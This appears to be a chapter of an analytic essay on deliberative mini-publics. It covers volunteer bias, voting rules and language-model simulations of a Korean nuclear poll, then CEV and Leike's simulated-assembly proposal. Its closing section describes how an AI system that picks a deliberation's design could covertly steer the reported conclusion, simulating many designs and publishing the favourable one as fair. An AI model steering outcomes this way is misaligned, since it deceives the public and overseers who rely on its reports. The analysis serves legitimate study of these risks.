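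Even if this effect is real, it would matter little for the result of a whole event. Suppose individual opinions have a standard deviation of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average opinion of nine randomly chosen tablemates then has a standard deviation of 0.1 (0.3/√9). If b₂ is 0.2, moving someone to a table whose average opinion is one standard deviation further left or right would change her final opinion by 0.02. Because some tables lean left and others right, most of these changes would cancel out across the room.

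### Who accepts the invitation

Random seating cannot correct for a lean shared by most participants. Organizers often invite thousands of people to fill a few dozen places. In the Finnish mini-public on COVID-19 restrictions, about 1.2% of those invited took part on both days. Organizers usually try to correct for this by choosing among the volunteers so that the final group matches the census on characteristics such as age, gender, education and region, but a group that matches can still hold unusual opinions.

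Suppose half the population is worried about climate change and half is not, and the two halves are identical in age, gender, education and region. The organizers of a climate assembly invite 10,000 people at random. Of the 5,000 who are worried, 4% (200 people) volunteer, compared with 1% (50 people) of the 5,000 who are not. The organizers then choose 100 members who exactly match the census on those four characteristics. Since none of these is related to worry about the climate, about 80 of the 100 will be worried.

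Now suppose that after deliberating, 80% of worried people and 30% of the others would support a tax on frequent flyers. The result for the whole public would be

0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 30% = 55%

but the assembly would report

0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30% = 70%

The briefing, the witnesses and the moderators might all have been excellent. The 15-point error comes entirely from who accepted the invitation.

The imbalance affects the small groups too. If the organizers divide the 100 members at random into groups of ten, about one group in ten will contain nobody from the unworried half of the population. In an assembly that reflected the public, about one group in a thousand would. Self-selection can therefore produce some of the like-minded groups that random assignment is supposed to prevent.

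In Luxembourg's climate assembly, 80% of members were satisfied with the government, compared with only 60% of the population. Satisfied people must therefore have been about 2.7 times as likely as dissatisfied people to end up in the assembly.

Luskin and colleagues say that the people least interested in a topic and least informed about it are especially likely to be missing from deliberative events. They recommend calling people repeatedly, paying them, and covering their travel and lodging to attract those who would not come for the topic alone. Organizers can also ask volunteers for their opinions and balance the sample on the answers. If half the public is worried about an issue, for example, choosing 50 worried and 50 unworried members would remove the error caused by uneven volunteering, provided that the unworried people who volunteered were typical of those who did not. But organizers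 can balance only the attitudes they think to ask about, and some people who distrust the organizers will never fill in the form.

### Majorities, unanimity and a common text

An assembly's voting rule can change its conclusion even if nobody's opinion changes. If a recommendation needs a two-thirds majority, the frequent-flyer tax passes with the 70% support in the skewed sample but fails with the 55% support in a representative one. In British Columbia's referendum on the single transferable vote, a majority voted in favor, but the proposal failed because the rule required 60%.

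A voting rule might also affect how people talk before they vote. In the Karlsruhe experiment, half the sessions used a median rule, under which each of the three members named an amount and the middle amount applied to everyone. If members named 4, 6 and 10, each would keep 6 points. The other sessions required unanimity, and a group that failed to agree got no allocation. The threat of losing everything might push members to agree.

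The voting rule made little difference. The average vote was to keep 5.7 points under the median rule and 5.3 under unanimity, a gap that chance could easily produce. Of the 37 groups using the median rule, 29 voted unanimously although they didn't have to. Only the selfish groups differed noticeably, averaging 7.6 under the median rule and 6.8 under unanimity. Jachimowicz and Puppe report this difference as significant, but their test treats 48 people as independent when they came from 16 groups, eight under each rule. Members of a group that voted unanimously all gave the same answer. Agreement may also have come more easily in groups of three strangers with a few euros at stake than it would in an assembly on pensions.

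The effect of a decision rule can depend on who is in the group. Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and Lee Shaker (2012) found that women generally had less voice and authority than men. The gap disappeared when a group with few women had to decide unanimously or when a group with many women decided by majority.

A likely reason is that people listen to those whose votes they need. In a group of four men and one woman, the men can decide without her under majority rule but need her agreement if the decision has to be unanimous. If the group has four women and one man, majority rule lets the women decide, while unanimity gives the man a veto. Organizers who want men and women to have an equal say therefore need to know the make-up of the groups before choosing a rule. Their choice may also affect the conclusions groups reach on subjects such as childcare or pensions, where men and women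 often have different experiences to report.

Deliberative polls need no decision rule because they do not ask the group for a decision. Luskin and colleagues think this is one of the main reasons their groups showed so little conformity. An assembly that seeks consensus asks its members to agree, so agreement is to be expected. A show of hands during deliberation can have a similar effect, because everyone can see which side is winning. But Luskin and colleagues compared deliberative polls only with one another, so they cannot measure how much difference the lack of a group decision makes.

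A jointly written statement may also recommend a position that nobody prefers. Suppose ten members of an assembly want a retirement age of 65, ten want 69, and all 20 sign a text that recommends 67. The compromise may be wise, and both sides may sincerely accept it. But a secret ballot held the same day, listing every age from 65 to 69, might give 67 no first choices. Readers of the text could easily conclude that the members had come to think 67 was best.

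Voting may have drawbacks. A comparison of 22 mini-publics, with 427 participants in all, examined whether people's preferences came to fit the reasons they recognized as relevant. The fit is close when two members who agree about the considerations also tend to agree about what to do. It improved in most of the events, but little or not at all in short ones that ended in a vote, had little influence on a decision and included no activities to build trust and shared rules within the group. Long events for ordinary citizens did well when they included such activities and had no vote, even if they had little influence on a decision.

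The researchers suggest that an approaching vote makes people defend a side instead of considering one another's reasons. This is plausible, but the short events with votes also lacked time and preparation. None of the 22 cases combined a vote with group-building activities, so the comparison cannot show whether good preparation would have prevented the problem. The comparison also measured how well people's preferences fitted their reasons, and an assembly could improve on that score without changing its conclusion.

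## Whether language models can simulate a deliberating public

Comparisons of real mini-publics are limited to the combinations of conditions that organizers happened to choose, and running assemblies under the others would be slow and expensive. Testing every combination of two briefing booklets, two witness lists and two voting rules takes eight designs, and repeating each design 20 times takes 160 assemblies. Language models could simulate these assemblies at a small fraction of the cost. If the simulated members responded to each design as people would, organizers could measure design sensitivity before inviting anyone.

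The simulated members are usually persona agents, which are language models each instructed to answer as a person with a given profile, such as a 62-year-old farmer with a high-school education. To stand in for a deliberating public, the agents have to start with roughly the public's opinions, and their discussion has to affect their final opinions. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tested six models on both requirements and then compared them with a real deliberative poll.

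### How a simulation works

The procedure in the main experiments had four steps:

1. Each agent received a profile with its age, sex, region, education and occupation, and a short life story.
2. It answered a policy question privately by choosing one of two positions.
3. Six agents, three on each side, formed a group. In each of three rounds, every agent read the whole discussion so far and added two to four sentences.
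4. After each round, the agents answered the question again. These answers never entered the discussion.

The model stores nothing between turns. The researchers' program sends it the profile and the discussion again each turn, so an agent's memory is only the text that the program includes.

Anyone who runs a simulation still has to choose a question, a briefing and the make-up of the groups, as the organizers of a human event do. They also have to choose the model, the profiles, the wording of the prompts and the contents of the memory. In the experiments of Jang and colleagues, each of these extra choices made a large difference in at least one case:

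| Choice | What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Six models answered a housing question with the same 640 profiles | Support for easing the income limits on home loans ranged from 16% to 100% |
| Profile | They added a life story to the agents' age, sex, education and region | Support for putting renewable-energy technology first fell from 76% to 12% |
| Prompt | They added one line restating the side the agent had already chosen | The share of agents that changed sides fell from 48% to 0% |
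| Memory | They hid an agent's own earlier statements when it answered | The share that changed sides rose from 0% to 47% |

In surveys of real Koreans, 53% supported easing the income limits and 51% put renewable-energy technology first. The last three rows come from GPT-6-sol, an OpenAI model that the researchers used for most of their tests.

### Opinions before any discussion

The 640 profiles came from a published collection of fictional Koreans, balanced by sex, age, education and region. The agents answered eight questions from two national surveys, one on the environment with 3,008 respondents and one on the low birth rate with 2,800. GPT-6-sol's agents missed the surveys' results by an average of 31 percentage points, and the other five models' agents missed by 23 to 31 points.

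The agents were often close to unanimous where the public was divided. For example, almost all of GPT-6-sol's agents would rather promote flexible work for parents than raise parental-leave pay, compared with 61% of Koreans.

The simulation was no more accurate about differences between groups. If a survey found women more favorable to a policy than men, a useful simulation should at least show the same. GPT-6-sol's agents matched the direction of the survey difference in 49 of 110 comparisons, reversed it in 51 and showed no difference in ten. Small differences in the surveys might be due to chance, but the agents did no better on the 39 comparisons where the human groups differed by more than five points, matching 14 and reversing 19.

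The agents' answers also varied too little within each demographic group. In one test, agents answered the original survey questions, which had up to nine options, by naming their first and second choices. Two agents of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same pair of options almost half the time, compared with 4% to 8% of the time for two real people matched in the same way. Much of a mini-public's value comes from disagreement between demographically similar people, and these agents would provide little of it.

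More detailed profiles did not solve the problem. Without any profile, GPT-6-sol's answers differed from the survey results by 41 points on average. Including age, sex, education and region reduced the error to 30 points, and adding the life story left it at 31. Using the original questionnaires did not help either, and American agents answering in English differed from American survey results by 33 points.

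### Debates and sealed monologues

The debates looked like deliberation in that agents responded to one another's points, gave more reasons as the rounds went on, and often changed sides. Jang and colleagues tested whether the exchange had caused those changes by running the same agents again in what they call a sealed monologue. Each agent still spoke three times and answered the question after each round, but saw only its own earlier statements.

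The table shows GPT-6-sol's results on the seven questions where the researchers could form groups that began with three agents on each side. The last two columns give the average number of agents, out of six, that supported the listed position at the end.

| Position | Koreans in favor | Agents in favor, before | After debate | After monologues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the environment before economic growth | 68% | 90% | 5.70 | 5.70 |
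| Rely on penalties rather than voluntary efforts | 54% | 43% | 2.50 | 1.95 |
| Adapt to climate change before changing energy sources | 70% | 97% | 5.95 | 6.00 |
| Develop renewable energy before recycling technology | 51% | 12% | 1.50 | 1.45 |
| Expand childcare before improving the curriculum | 58% | 79% | 5.55 | 5.80 |
| Help families through tax benefits rather than cash | 56% | 11% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
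| Ease limits on home loans before reserving more homes for families | 53% | 98% | 5.70 | 5.55 |

On tax benefits, nearly every agent that began on the less popular side had left it by the end, whether or not it had other agents to talk to. The groups moved toward the answer most agents gave at the start, even when the public was almost evenly divided.

Across the six models, agents changed sides 41% to 50% of the time in debates and 39% to 44% of the time in monologues. In five of the models, the groups' average final split was nearly the same after debates as after monologues. Asking the question again without letting the agents speak changed only 16% of GPT-6-sol's answers and left the groups close to an even split. Writing its own statements therefore seems to change an agent's position more than reading other agents' statements does, but the reason is unclear from these experiments.

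The other agents' words did have some effect. In individual groups, the results of a debate and a monologue differed more than those of two runs of the same monologue. For GPT-6-sol, the extra difference was about a third of an agent per group. Most of it came from the question about penalties, the only one on which its agents were seriously divided.

People might have behaved the same way, since they also change their minds by thinking alone. In the experiment with a self-reflection chatbot, about 30% of participants changed their rating of a policy before discussing it with anyone. Nobody has put real Koreans through sealed monologues on these eight questions, so we don't know how much their opinions would have changed. The result does show that when agents change their opinions after exchanging arguments, the exchange did not necessarily cause the change.

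Reading the transcripts would not reveal the problem. Two other language models scored them for justification, respect and concern for the common good, and rated the monologues at least as highly as the debates. Debates in which no agent changed sides also scored as well as lively ones on almost every measure. The scores are rough, since two human coders agreed only weakly about how well an argument was justified.

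### The real poll on two nuclear reactors

South Korea's government held a deliberative poll in 2017 on whether to finish two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. President Moon Jae-in had promised to phase out nuclear power and had stopped construction, although the reactors were already 28.8% complete.

According to Participedia, the organizers surveyed 20,000 people and found 5,981 willing to take part. They chose 500 of them, balancing the group by gender, age and opinion on the reactors, and 471 stayed to the end. Each received a 70-page book in which the two sides had written their own chapters. The case for construction came first in half the copies and second in the rest. The organizers also provided 11 video lectures. At a three-day forum in October, the panelists listened to presentations, talked in groups of nine or ten, and sent questions to both sides.

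In the final count, 59.5% supported resuming construction and 40.5% supported halting it. Moon accepted the result. Most panelists also wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power in the long run. In *Policy Shift of Energy Policy and the ‘Public Opinion’ in South Korea*, Isozaki (2018) infers that they saw no practical way to switch to other sources at once.

Jang and colleagues compare the share who supported resuming among those who chose a side. It was 57.0% at the start, 59.3% after the book and lectures, and 59.2% after the forum. This share barely changed, but it excludes the undecided, who fell from 35.8% of the panel at the start to 3.3% at the end. As shares of the whole panel, support for resuming rose from about 37% to 57%, and support for halting from about 28% to 39%.

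Many people made up their minds at the forum. *Analysis of the results of Participatory Surveys for Public Deliberation* (Kim, Lee and Ngumo, 2019) puts the number of undecided panelists at about 130 before the three days and about 13 afterwards. If these figures are right, the panelists who made up their minds there split roughly six to four in favor of resuming. Those who had already chosen a side had split in the same proportion, so the share in favor stayed at 59%. Some people may also have switched sides in both directions. World Nuclear News' *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units* quotes the head of the commission that ran the poll as saying that support for resuming rose in every age group, most sharply among people in their 20s and 30s.

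### The simulated poll

The commission had released the individual answers to its first survey, so the researchers could base their agents on real respondents. They built 498 agents for each model, using each respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party, and matched the panel's mix of initial opinions, sex and age. The agents did not see their respondents' opinions in the main test. They answered the question, read a short summary of each side's case, answered again, and then debated in 83 groups of six. The table gives the percentage who supported resuming among those who chose a side:

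| | At the start | After information | After debate | After monologues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

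Before the agents read anything, support for resuming ranged from 29% to 89% across models. Reading the summaries lowered support in five of the six models, by as much as 28 points, while the real panel's support rose slightly after the book and lectures. After the debates, a majority of agents opposed resuming in every model. The sealed monologues also ended with a majority opposed in every model, although the percentages differed from those after the debates by up to nine points.

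The same side won in all six models' simulations, but the real panel chose the other side by a wide margin. Agreement among the models was therefore no sign of accuracy, though it might have made an organizer confident in the result.

Letting agents remain undecided did not fix this. At the start, between 11% and 67% of the agents were undecided, depending on the model. GPT-4.1-mini's 37% was close to the real figure. But after the debates, none of the models matched the panel's split between resuming, halting and undecided.

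When Jang and colleagues told each agent which side its real respondent had taken in the first survey, the final shares came closer to the panel's, and five models ended with a narrow majority for resuming. This doesn't show that the simulation improved, because the agents mostly kept to the side they had been given. In every model, at least 88% of the agents whose own answers had been different ended on that side.

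All six models could name the panel's recommendation when the researchers asked directly, so remembering it may have influenced their simulations. The researchers reran the simulation with invented place names, and no model came more than two points closer to the real panel. With those names, GPT-6-luna's final support for resuming fell from 45% to 19%, so even the name of the plant could matter a great deal.

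The agents did better at ranking groups. In 21 comparisons, two groups of real respondents, such as supporters of different parties, differed by more than five points in the first survey. The models ranked the groups correctly in 17 to 21 of these. That is far better than in the national surveys, perhaps because these agents had a party affiliation and people's views on nuclear power often follow party lines. But the average error within each group was between 10 and 32 points. Such a simulation might help an organizer guess which groups will disagree about a reactor, but it would poorly predict how many people in each group will support it.

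### How fair the comparison was

The simulated poll involved much less information and discussion than the real one. Each summary had about 340 Korean characters, and the agents saw no lectures and questioned no experts. Each group's debate consisted of 18 short statements, while the real panelists had four hour-long sessions in small groups. The agents had five facts about the people they represented and no life stories, although life stories had not helped in the earlier tests. The models also ran with extended reasoning switched off. A simulation without these limits might do better.

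The researchers wrote the summaries themselves, and their wording may have contributed to the fall in support. The summary for halting ended with the claim that the long-term risk outweighed the money already spent. The summary for resuming listed costs, safety standards and jobs but had no such conclusion. Real people might also have turned against the reactors after reading these summaries. Testing this would require giving people the same summaries or giving the agents the real book.

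The comparison also rests on a single poll, in which the split among people with an opinion barely changed, so a program that always predicted no change would have done well. It would be worth repeating the test on a poll where opinion changed a lot, such as the Dallas one on the newborn bond. The commission never released individual answers from its later surveys, so nobody can check whether the agents that changed sides resembled the people who did.

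These limits leave open how well a better simulation could perform. They don't affect the finding that the six models differed by 60 points before any briefing, even though their agents had the same profiles and were given the same question.

### When a design is tested on agents

An inaccurate simulation could still be useful for comparing designs if its error stayed the same. Let S(d) be the simulated result under conditions d and J(d) the real one, with the population and issue fixed. If the simulation is always wrong by the same amount k, then

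S(d) = J(d) + k

and for two designs

S(d₂) − S(d₁) = J(d₂) − J(d₁)

An organizer could tolerate agents that were 15 points too hostile to nuclear power whichever booklet they read. The error would cancel out when the organizer compared results between booklets, so the simulation would still give the correct design sensitivity.

The Korean results give little reason to expect a model's error to stay the same across designs. GPT-6-luna's error was +12.5 points before information, +4.0 after it and −14.2 after the debate. Qwen-3.8-flash's errors were about +32, +2 and −16. GPT-6-sol was steadier, at −10, −18 and −15, but its error still changed by more than the real panel's opinion did. These figures compare stages of one event rather than two competing designs, and the information differed between stages. Still, if the error changes this much when agents read a summary, it might also change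 when they read a different one.

A simulation can therefore respond to a change of design in a way the public would not. Suppose an organizer has agents read a new booklet, and their support for a reactor falls by 20 points. She may rewrite the booklet to remove a slant that would not have influenced any human reader. A simulation can also miss an effect that a design would have on the public. On six of the seven questions in the earlier debates, GPT-6-sol's groups reached similar final positions whether all their members had started on one side, all on the other, or three on each. An organizer might conclude that the make-up of the groups hardly matters, although like-minded human groups in Colorado moved in opposite directions.

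The agents also reacted strangely to the source of an argument. Jang and colleagues gave them the same argument against their current position but varied its stated source. Among GPT-6-sol agents, 93% switched sides when the argument was presented as their own last statement, 75% when no source was given, 34% when it was attributed to an expert, and 18% when it was attributed to another participant. Agents based on all six models switched less often for an expert than for an unnamed source. Someone using these agents to simulate a deliberation might conclude that witnesses are more persuasive when they are not identified.

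Participants probably influence one another more in a real discussion than in a simulated one. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) reports that the support voiced in deliberation strongly predicts later shifts in the group's opinion, especially when speakers justify it well. This is a correlation, and some speakers may have been voicing a shift that was already under way. But if persuasion explains part of it, simulations whose agents discount one another's arguments will underestimate the effects of conditions that work through discussion, such as moderation and seating.

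### Rehearsing a mini-public

Some scholars of deliberation propose using simulated deliberation to rehearse for real events rather than to predict what the public would conclude. Human participants would still make the judgments. For example, a trainee moderator could watch a simulated discussion, step in when one member dominated it, and see how the others responded. She could then return to the same moment and try something else, which she couldn't do with a human group. Several trainees could also practice on the same starting situation and compare what happened.

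Training moderators with simulated speakers requires the speakers to behave enough like people for the practice to carry over, but they need not hold the public's opinions. Simulated speakers tend to be orderly and responsive, whereas real ones interrupt, lose track of the discussion or say nothing for an hour. A trainee would also need to work with experienced moderators.

Rehearsal could also help organizers find arguments they have missed. In Jang and colleagues' debates, the average agent gave 2.3 distinct reasons in its first statement and 4.1 across all three statements, and about three-quarters of the agents gave reasons for both sides. Jang and colleagues think this use is more promising than predicting opinion, but they had no record of the arguments real Koreans would make, so they could not check whether the agents' reasons were the ones that mattered to people.

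Most simulations restrict agents to fixed answers, which limits what researchers can learn from them. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Too Open for Opinion?*, reviewed 53 simulation studies and found that only 11 included any open-ended answers. They argue that free text can reveal concerns the researchers did not think to list, and can help them discover before a survey starts that a question is confusing. Researchers can't learn either of these things from an agent that has to choose between "resume" and "halt".

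Panelists in the real Korean poll raised concerns that such a format could miss. When the final survey asked them to say in their own words what the government should do next, many asked for safety measures or compensation for people living near the plants. Kim and Yim (2018), in *Compensation to Local Residents*, found almost nothing about moving or compensating residents in the materials, but the side that wanted to halt construction had raised the subject in its last presentation. They attribute these requests to recency bias, the tendency to give too much weight to what one heard last. But they had no comparison group that missed the presentation, and the speaker may have named something panelists already cared about. In either case, an open-ended rehearsal might have brought up the topic in time to put it in the book and let both sides respond.

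Agents can be more dependable when researchers do not ask them to form opinions. In *Evaluation of Alternative-Based Information Systems for Deliberative Polling using an Agentic Simulator*, Alssadi, Alawaji and colleagues (2026) assign each agent an opinion between −1 and 1. The agent votes yes if the number is above zero and no if it is below, whatever it reads. Before voting, it receives a short list of arguments that earlier voters used, and it may reuse one, write its own or give none.

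The simulator measures how much of the debate each voter gets to see. For one side of the question, the measure is

coverage = distinct reasons in the recommended list ÷ distinct reasons given so far

If earlier voters have given 25 reasons for a proposal and the list contains ten of them, coverage is 0.4. Alssadi and colleagues used the simulator to vary the length of the list, the number of voters and how often voters wrote new arguments. They also simulated a coordinated group trying to manipulate which arguments others saw. Flooding the system made coverage collapse. Weighting each link between arguments by how many voters had made it protected coverage much better than weighting all links equally.

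These results concern the method of recommending arguments, so they do not depend on whether the agents' opinions match the public's. The assumptions about behavior still matter, because real manipulators might use a tactic that the simulator leaves out. Since reading never changes an agent's vote, the simulator also cannot show what people would decide after seeing a fuller list of arguments.

Some supporters would also use simulations to give officials a quick idea of considered public opinion when there is no time to convene an assembly. The Korean test counts most heavily against this use. An official who had relied on any of the six models in 2017 would have told the president that an informed public wanted to abandon the reactors.

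## Whether an AI that sets the conditions chooses the outcome

Future models may simulate people better than the six in the Korean test did. But an official with a perfectly accurate simulator would still have to decide which deliberation to simulate, including the booklet, witnesses and voting rule. If she leaves that decision to an AI system, and different designs would lead the public to different conclusions, the system's choice of design may determine the conclusion it reports. This problem arises in two proposals for making AI act on what people would want after reflection.

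### Coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the older proposal in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He asked what goal programmers should give an AI far more intelligent than any person. He begins with Fred, who can have one of two boxes and wants the one with a diamond in it. Fred asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is to take box A, but his "volition" is to have box B, because he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was.

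Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, extends this idea to all of humanity and to much harder questions. The AI would work out what people would wish for if they knew more, could think faster, "were more the people we wished we were" and had matured further together. It would then act where those wishes agreed. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI, describes the calculation as a prediction of what idealized people would want. This makes CEV a forecast of humanity's considered judgment under far more demanding conditions than those of the Dallas weekend.

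Yudkowsky calls the program that makes this forecast the initial dynamic. Its programmers would have to specify how to model a person's learning and people's influence on one another, and how to combine conflicting wishes. He thought that a strong, clear preference of 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused preference of 60%, and he did not want a simple majority vote. Once running, the program would work out what program people would want in its place, and rewrite itself to match. The programmers would only need a satisfactory first version, because later versions could correct mistakes in the first.

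He was unsure whether all satisfactory starting points would lead to essentially the same final program or to different ones, each best by its own standards. He accepted that the programmers' choices "will make huge differences." He offered to roll thirteen dice to generate the random numbers the program would need.

To check that he was not favoring his own side, Yudkowsky imagined religious terrorists writing the AI and asked what he would advise them to do if they honestly wanted to avoid a terrible mistake. He would want them to consult the extrapolated wishes of all humanity instead of their own beliefs, so he held himself to the same rule. Like the standard of a defensible design, this rule favors conditions that both sides could accept. It narrows the choice of conditions, but two programmers who follow it could still model learning or combine wishes differently.

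### Leike's simulated mini-publics

*A proposal for importing society's values* (Leike, 2023) described a system that engineers could start building with the language models of the time. Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, posted it on his personal blog as his own view. He wanted the public to have a say in how a chatbot should respond to a request for a racist joke or a question about abortion, which employees of AI companies mostly decide for themselves. But a chatbot faces millions of such questions, and he estimated that one reasonably representative mini-public would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

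His plan has four steps:

1. Developers collect questions on which reasonable people with the same information could disagree because they value different things.
2. They pay people from varied backgrounds to deliberate on these questions with the help of AI assistants, and record the discussions and decisions. Each participant also writes a page or two about the experiences and beliefs behind their views.
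3. They train a language model to imitate the participants, using these written backgrounds.
4. When a new question comes up, copies of the model with different backgrounds deliberate on it, and the system combines their views into an answer.

A user who objected to a chatbot's reply could press a button to have a simulated mini-public consider whether the reply was appropriate. She could read the discussion or join in. If the mini-public disagreed with the chatbot, she could send its conclusion to human reviewers, who might add it to the chatbot's training. Leike thought people should always take part in important decisions, and he meant the simulation as a cheap approximation for the rest.

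He called the plan a concrete step toward CEV, though it is more modest in that the model imitates people as they are now. If human values change, the developers have to record new deliberations, so the system can't make moral progress faster than the public does.

Researchers have since built parts of this. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) says on its page *Alignment Assemblies* that it worked with the AI developer Anthropic to train a model on a constitution, or set of principles for its behavior, that a representative group of a thousand Americans had helped write. Tessler and colleagues' Habermas Machine predicts how the members of a group would rank draft statements. Both start from the views of real participants. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) mentions a proposal by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues that is closer to Leike's final step. They would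 simulate citizens' assemblies and use the results to align powerful AI systems.

The Korean simulations give reason for caution about such plans, but they did not test Leike's. Jang and colleagues gave existing models profiles to follow without first training them on recordings of people deliberating. A model trained on such recordings might do better.

Mini-publics can also provide a standard for judging how AI models influence opinion. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx had 4,088 Americans discuss 65 policy proposals with six leading language models. Their benchmark, DeliberationBench, compares the models' influence with the opinion changes in four earlier deliberative polls. This defines good influence without relying on a developer's politics. But if developers trained their models to match the polls, the booklets and expert panels used over a few weekends of polling would affect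 conversations with millions of people who had never seen them.

### From the design to the result

The worry about these systems can be put as an argument:

1. On some issues, the conclusion a population reaches depends on the deliberative conditions.
2. On some of those issues, different defensible designs lead to opposite conclusions.
3. An AI system picks the design.
4. Therefore, on those issues, the AI system picks the conclusion.

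Premise 1 has fairly good support. At Yale, votes for the long paper tripled in groups whose moderators argued for it. But the rules of any well-run event forbid moderators from arguing for one side, so that experiment does not show that defensible designs lead to different conclusions.

Premise 2 is harder to establish because it requires two designs that informed opponents could both accept but that lead to opposite majorities. The experiments on witnesses, briefings and moderators produced no such pair. The assemblies in British Columbia and Ontario recommended different electoral systems, but the provinces differed in many ways besides the design of their assemblies. The premise is most plausible when opinion is closely divided. Leike saw a version of this problem in his own plan. A simulated participant who knows nothing about a subject may not know what to ask, and he wondered how to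 help her get started without pushing her onto a path that affects her final decision.

Whether premise 3 is true depends on the system. In Leike's plan, an AI would research and write a neutral briefing in the style of Wikipedia, and could also act as an impartial facilitator. People would choose the participants' backgrounds and the method of combining their views. He lists debate until the participants compromise, a ranked vote, and quadratic voting, which gives more influence on an issue to people who care a lot about it. He warns that a bad method could ruin the whole process. In CEV, the programmers write the initial dynamic, but the program may then replace its own rules. So in both proposals, humans set some conditions and the AI sets others, and the AI can pick only among the conclusions that the human choices leave open.

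Even if all three premises are true, "picks" has a different meaning in premise 3 than it needs in the conclusion. A child who picks the winning ticket in a raffle determines who gets the prize, but she doesn't choose the winner unless she can read the names. The argument shows that an AI can determine a conclusion by picking a design. Whether it also chooses the conclusion depends on what information about the results it used to pick the design.

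### Four designs for one question

Suppose a government wants to know what informed citizens would think of two pension reforms. Employers and unions have accepted four designs as fair, and a simulator predicts exactly how much support each reform would get under each design:

| Design | Raise the retirement age | Let people draw a pension while working part-time |
|---|---|---|
| The booklet opens with the health of manual workers | 44% | 61% |
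| Campaigners on both sides choose the witnesses | 48% | 64% |
| The members choose the witnesses | 53% | 66% |
| The booklet opens with the public finances | 58% | 70% |

On the retirement age, two designs produce a majority against and two a majority in favor. Averaging the results looks like a neutral way out:

(44 + 48 + 53 + 58) / 4 = 50.75

This gives a narrow majority in favor. But equal weights are a choice too. If the design that opens with manual workers counts twice, the average becomes

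(2 × 44 + 48 + 53 + 58) / 5 = 49.4

and the majority is against. In fact, any weight more than one and a half times that of each other design is enough to reverse it.

This can happen without anyone intending to change the weights. The system might have two versions of the booklet on manual workers, one about builders and one about nurses. If both produce 44% support and the system treats them as separate designs, that approach gets double weight. The same question arose in the briefing for Tomorrow's Europe, which combined several policies into a single approach. Using the median doesn't help, because adding a second design at 44% lowers the median from 50.5% to 48%.

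For the part-time reform, however, the system can't reverse the majority by picking a design or changing the weights, because every weighted average of the four results lies between 61% and 70%. The choice would change the outcome only under a stricter rule. If reforms needed two-thirds support, this one would pass only under the design that opens with the public finances.

CEV includes a safeguard for cases like the retirement age. Yudkowsky called unpredictability in what people would want "spread", and wrote that when the spread is too great, a young AI should leave the matter open for people to decide rather than guess. He also thought that an AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. An AI following these rules might introduce part-time pensions and leave the retirement age alone.

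Abstaining when the designs disagree is a good answer to much of the worry, but somebody still has to decide how much disagreement is too much. Abstaining also favors one side. If the retirement age stays at 65 because the designs disagree, the people who wanted to keep it there get their way. An AI that only reports opinion can avoid this problem by publishing the whole range of results, from 44% to 58%, but a chatbot asked for a joke has to either write it or refuse.

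### What the system knows when it picks

Suppose parliament decides, before anyone runs a simulation, that the assembly's members should choose the witnesses. If the AI then reports 53% support for raising the retirement age, it is predicting that about 53% of a random sample of citizens would support the change if they deliberated in this way. The prediction might be wrong, and a real assembly could show that. But the AI did not choose the answer by choosing the conditions, and citizens who dislike the conditions can complain to parliament.

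In practice, nobody specifies every condition of a deliberation. Staff in British Columbia had to decide whether the legislature could grow, because the written mandate did not mention it. An AI would have many more gaps to fill. If the rules for a balanced booklet leave 20 yes-or-no decisions about its contents, more than a million different booklets (2²⁰) satisfy them. Simulation adds technical decisions about the model and the prompts, and such decisions greatly affected the Korean agents. The more of these decisions the AI makes, the less its report is a prediction under conditions that someone else set.

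Now suppose parliament lets the AI pick one of the four designs, and the AI picks before simulating any of them. Its pick determines the majority on the retirement age, but arbitrarily. If each design is equally likely to be picked, both sides have an even chance of winning. The losers could reasonably object that pension policy should not depend on a lottery, but not that the lottery was rigged against them. Rolling Yudkowsky's dice is a choice of this kind.

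It is hard to be sure that a language model can't predict how the design it picks will affect the conclusion. Its training data contain many arguments about pensions, so even without running a simulation it may be able to predict that a booklet about the public finances will raise support. It may also have habits, such as always opening its briefings with costs, which could tilt conclusions on health care and schools as well as pensions even though no result influenced its choice. Drawing designs at random from a published list would solve both problems, if people on different sides had agreed on the list.

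The AI's influence is most serious when it simulates all four designs before picking one. A system that prefers a higher retirement age could pick the design that gives 58%, describe it truthfully, predict its result accurately and defend it as fair. It would still be steering, because it would have chosen the conditions to get the conclusion it wanted. Outsiders who saw only the published design could not tell whether the AI had picked it before or after seeing the simulated results.

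An AI could steer the outcome without a hidden political goal. If a company trained its system to pick the deliberations whose conclusions users rate most highly, the system would tend to report that an informed public agrees with its users.

Cheap simulation makes steering easier because it allows a search through many designs, whereas a ministry could hardly afford to run 20 real assemblies and publish only the one it liked. Suppose that support for a reform across defensible designs follows a bell curve with an average of 45% and a standard deviation of 5 points. Most designs would produce a majority against the reform. But the most favorable of 20 randomly chosen designs would average about 54% support (45 + 1.87 × 5), and the most favorable of 100 about 57.5%.

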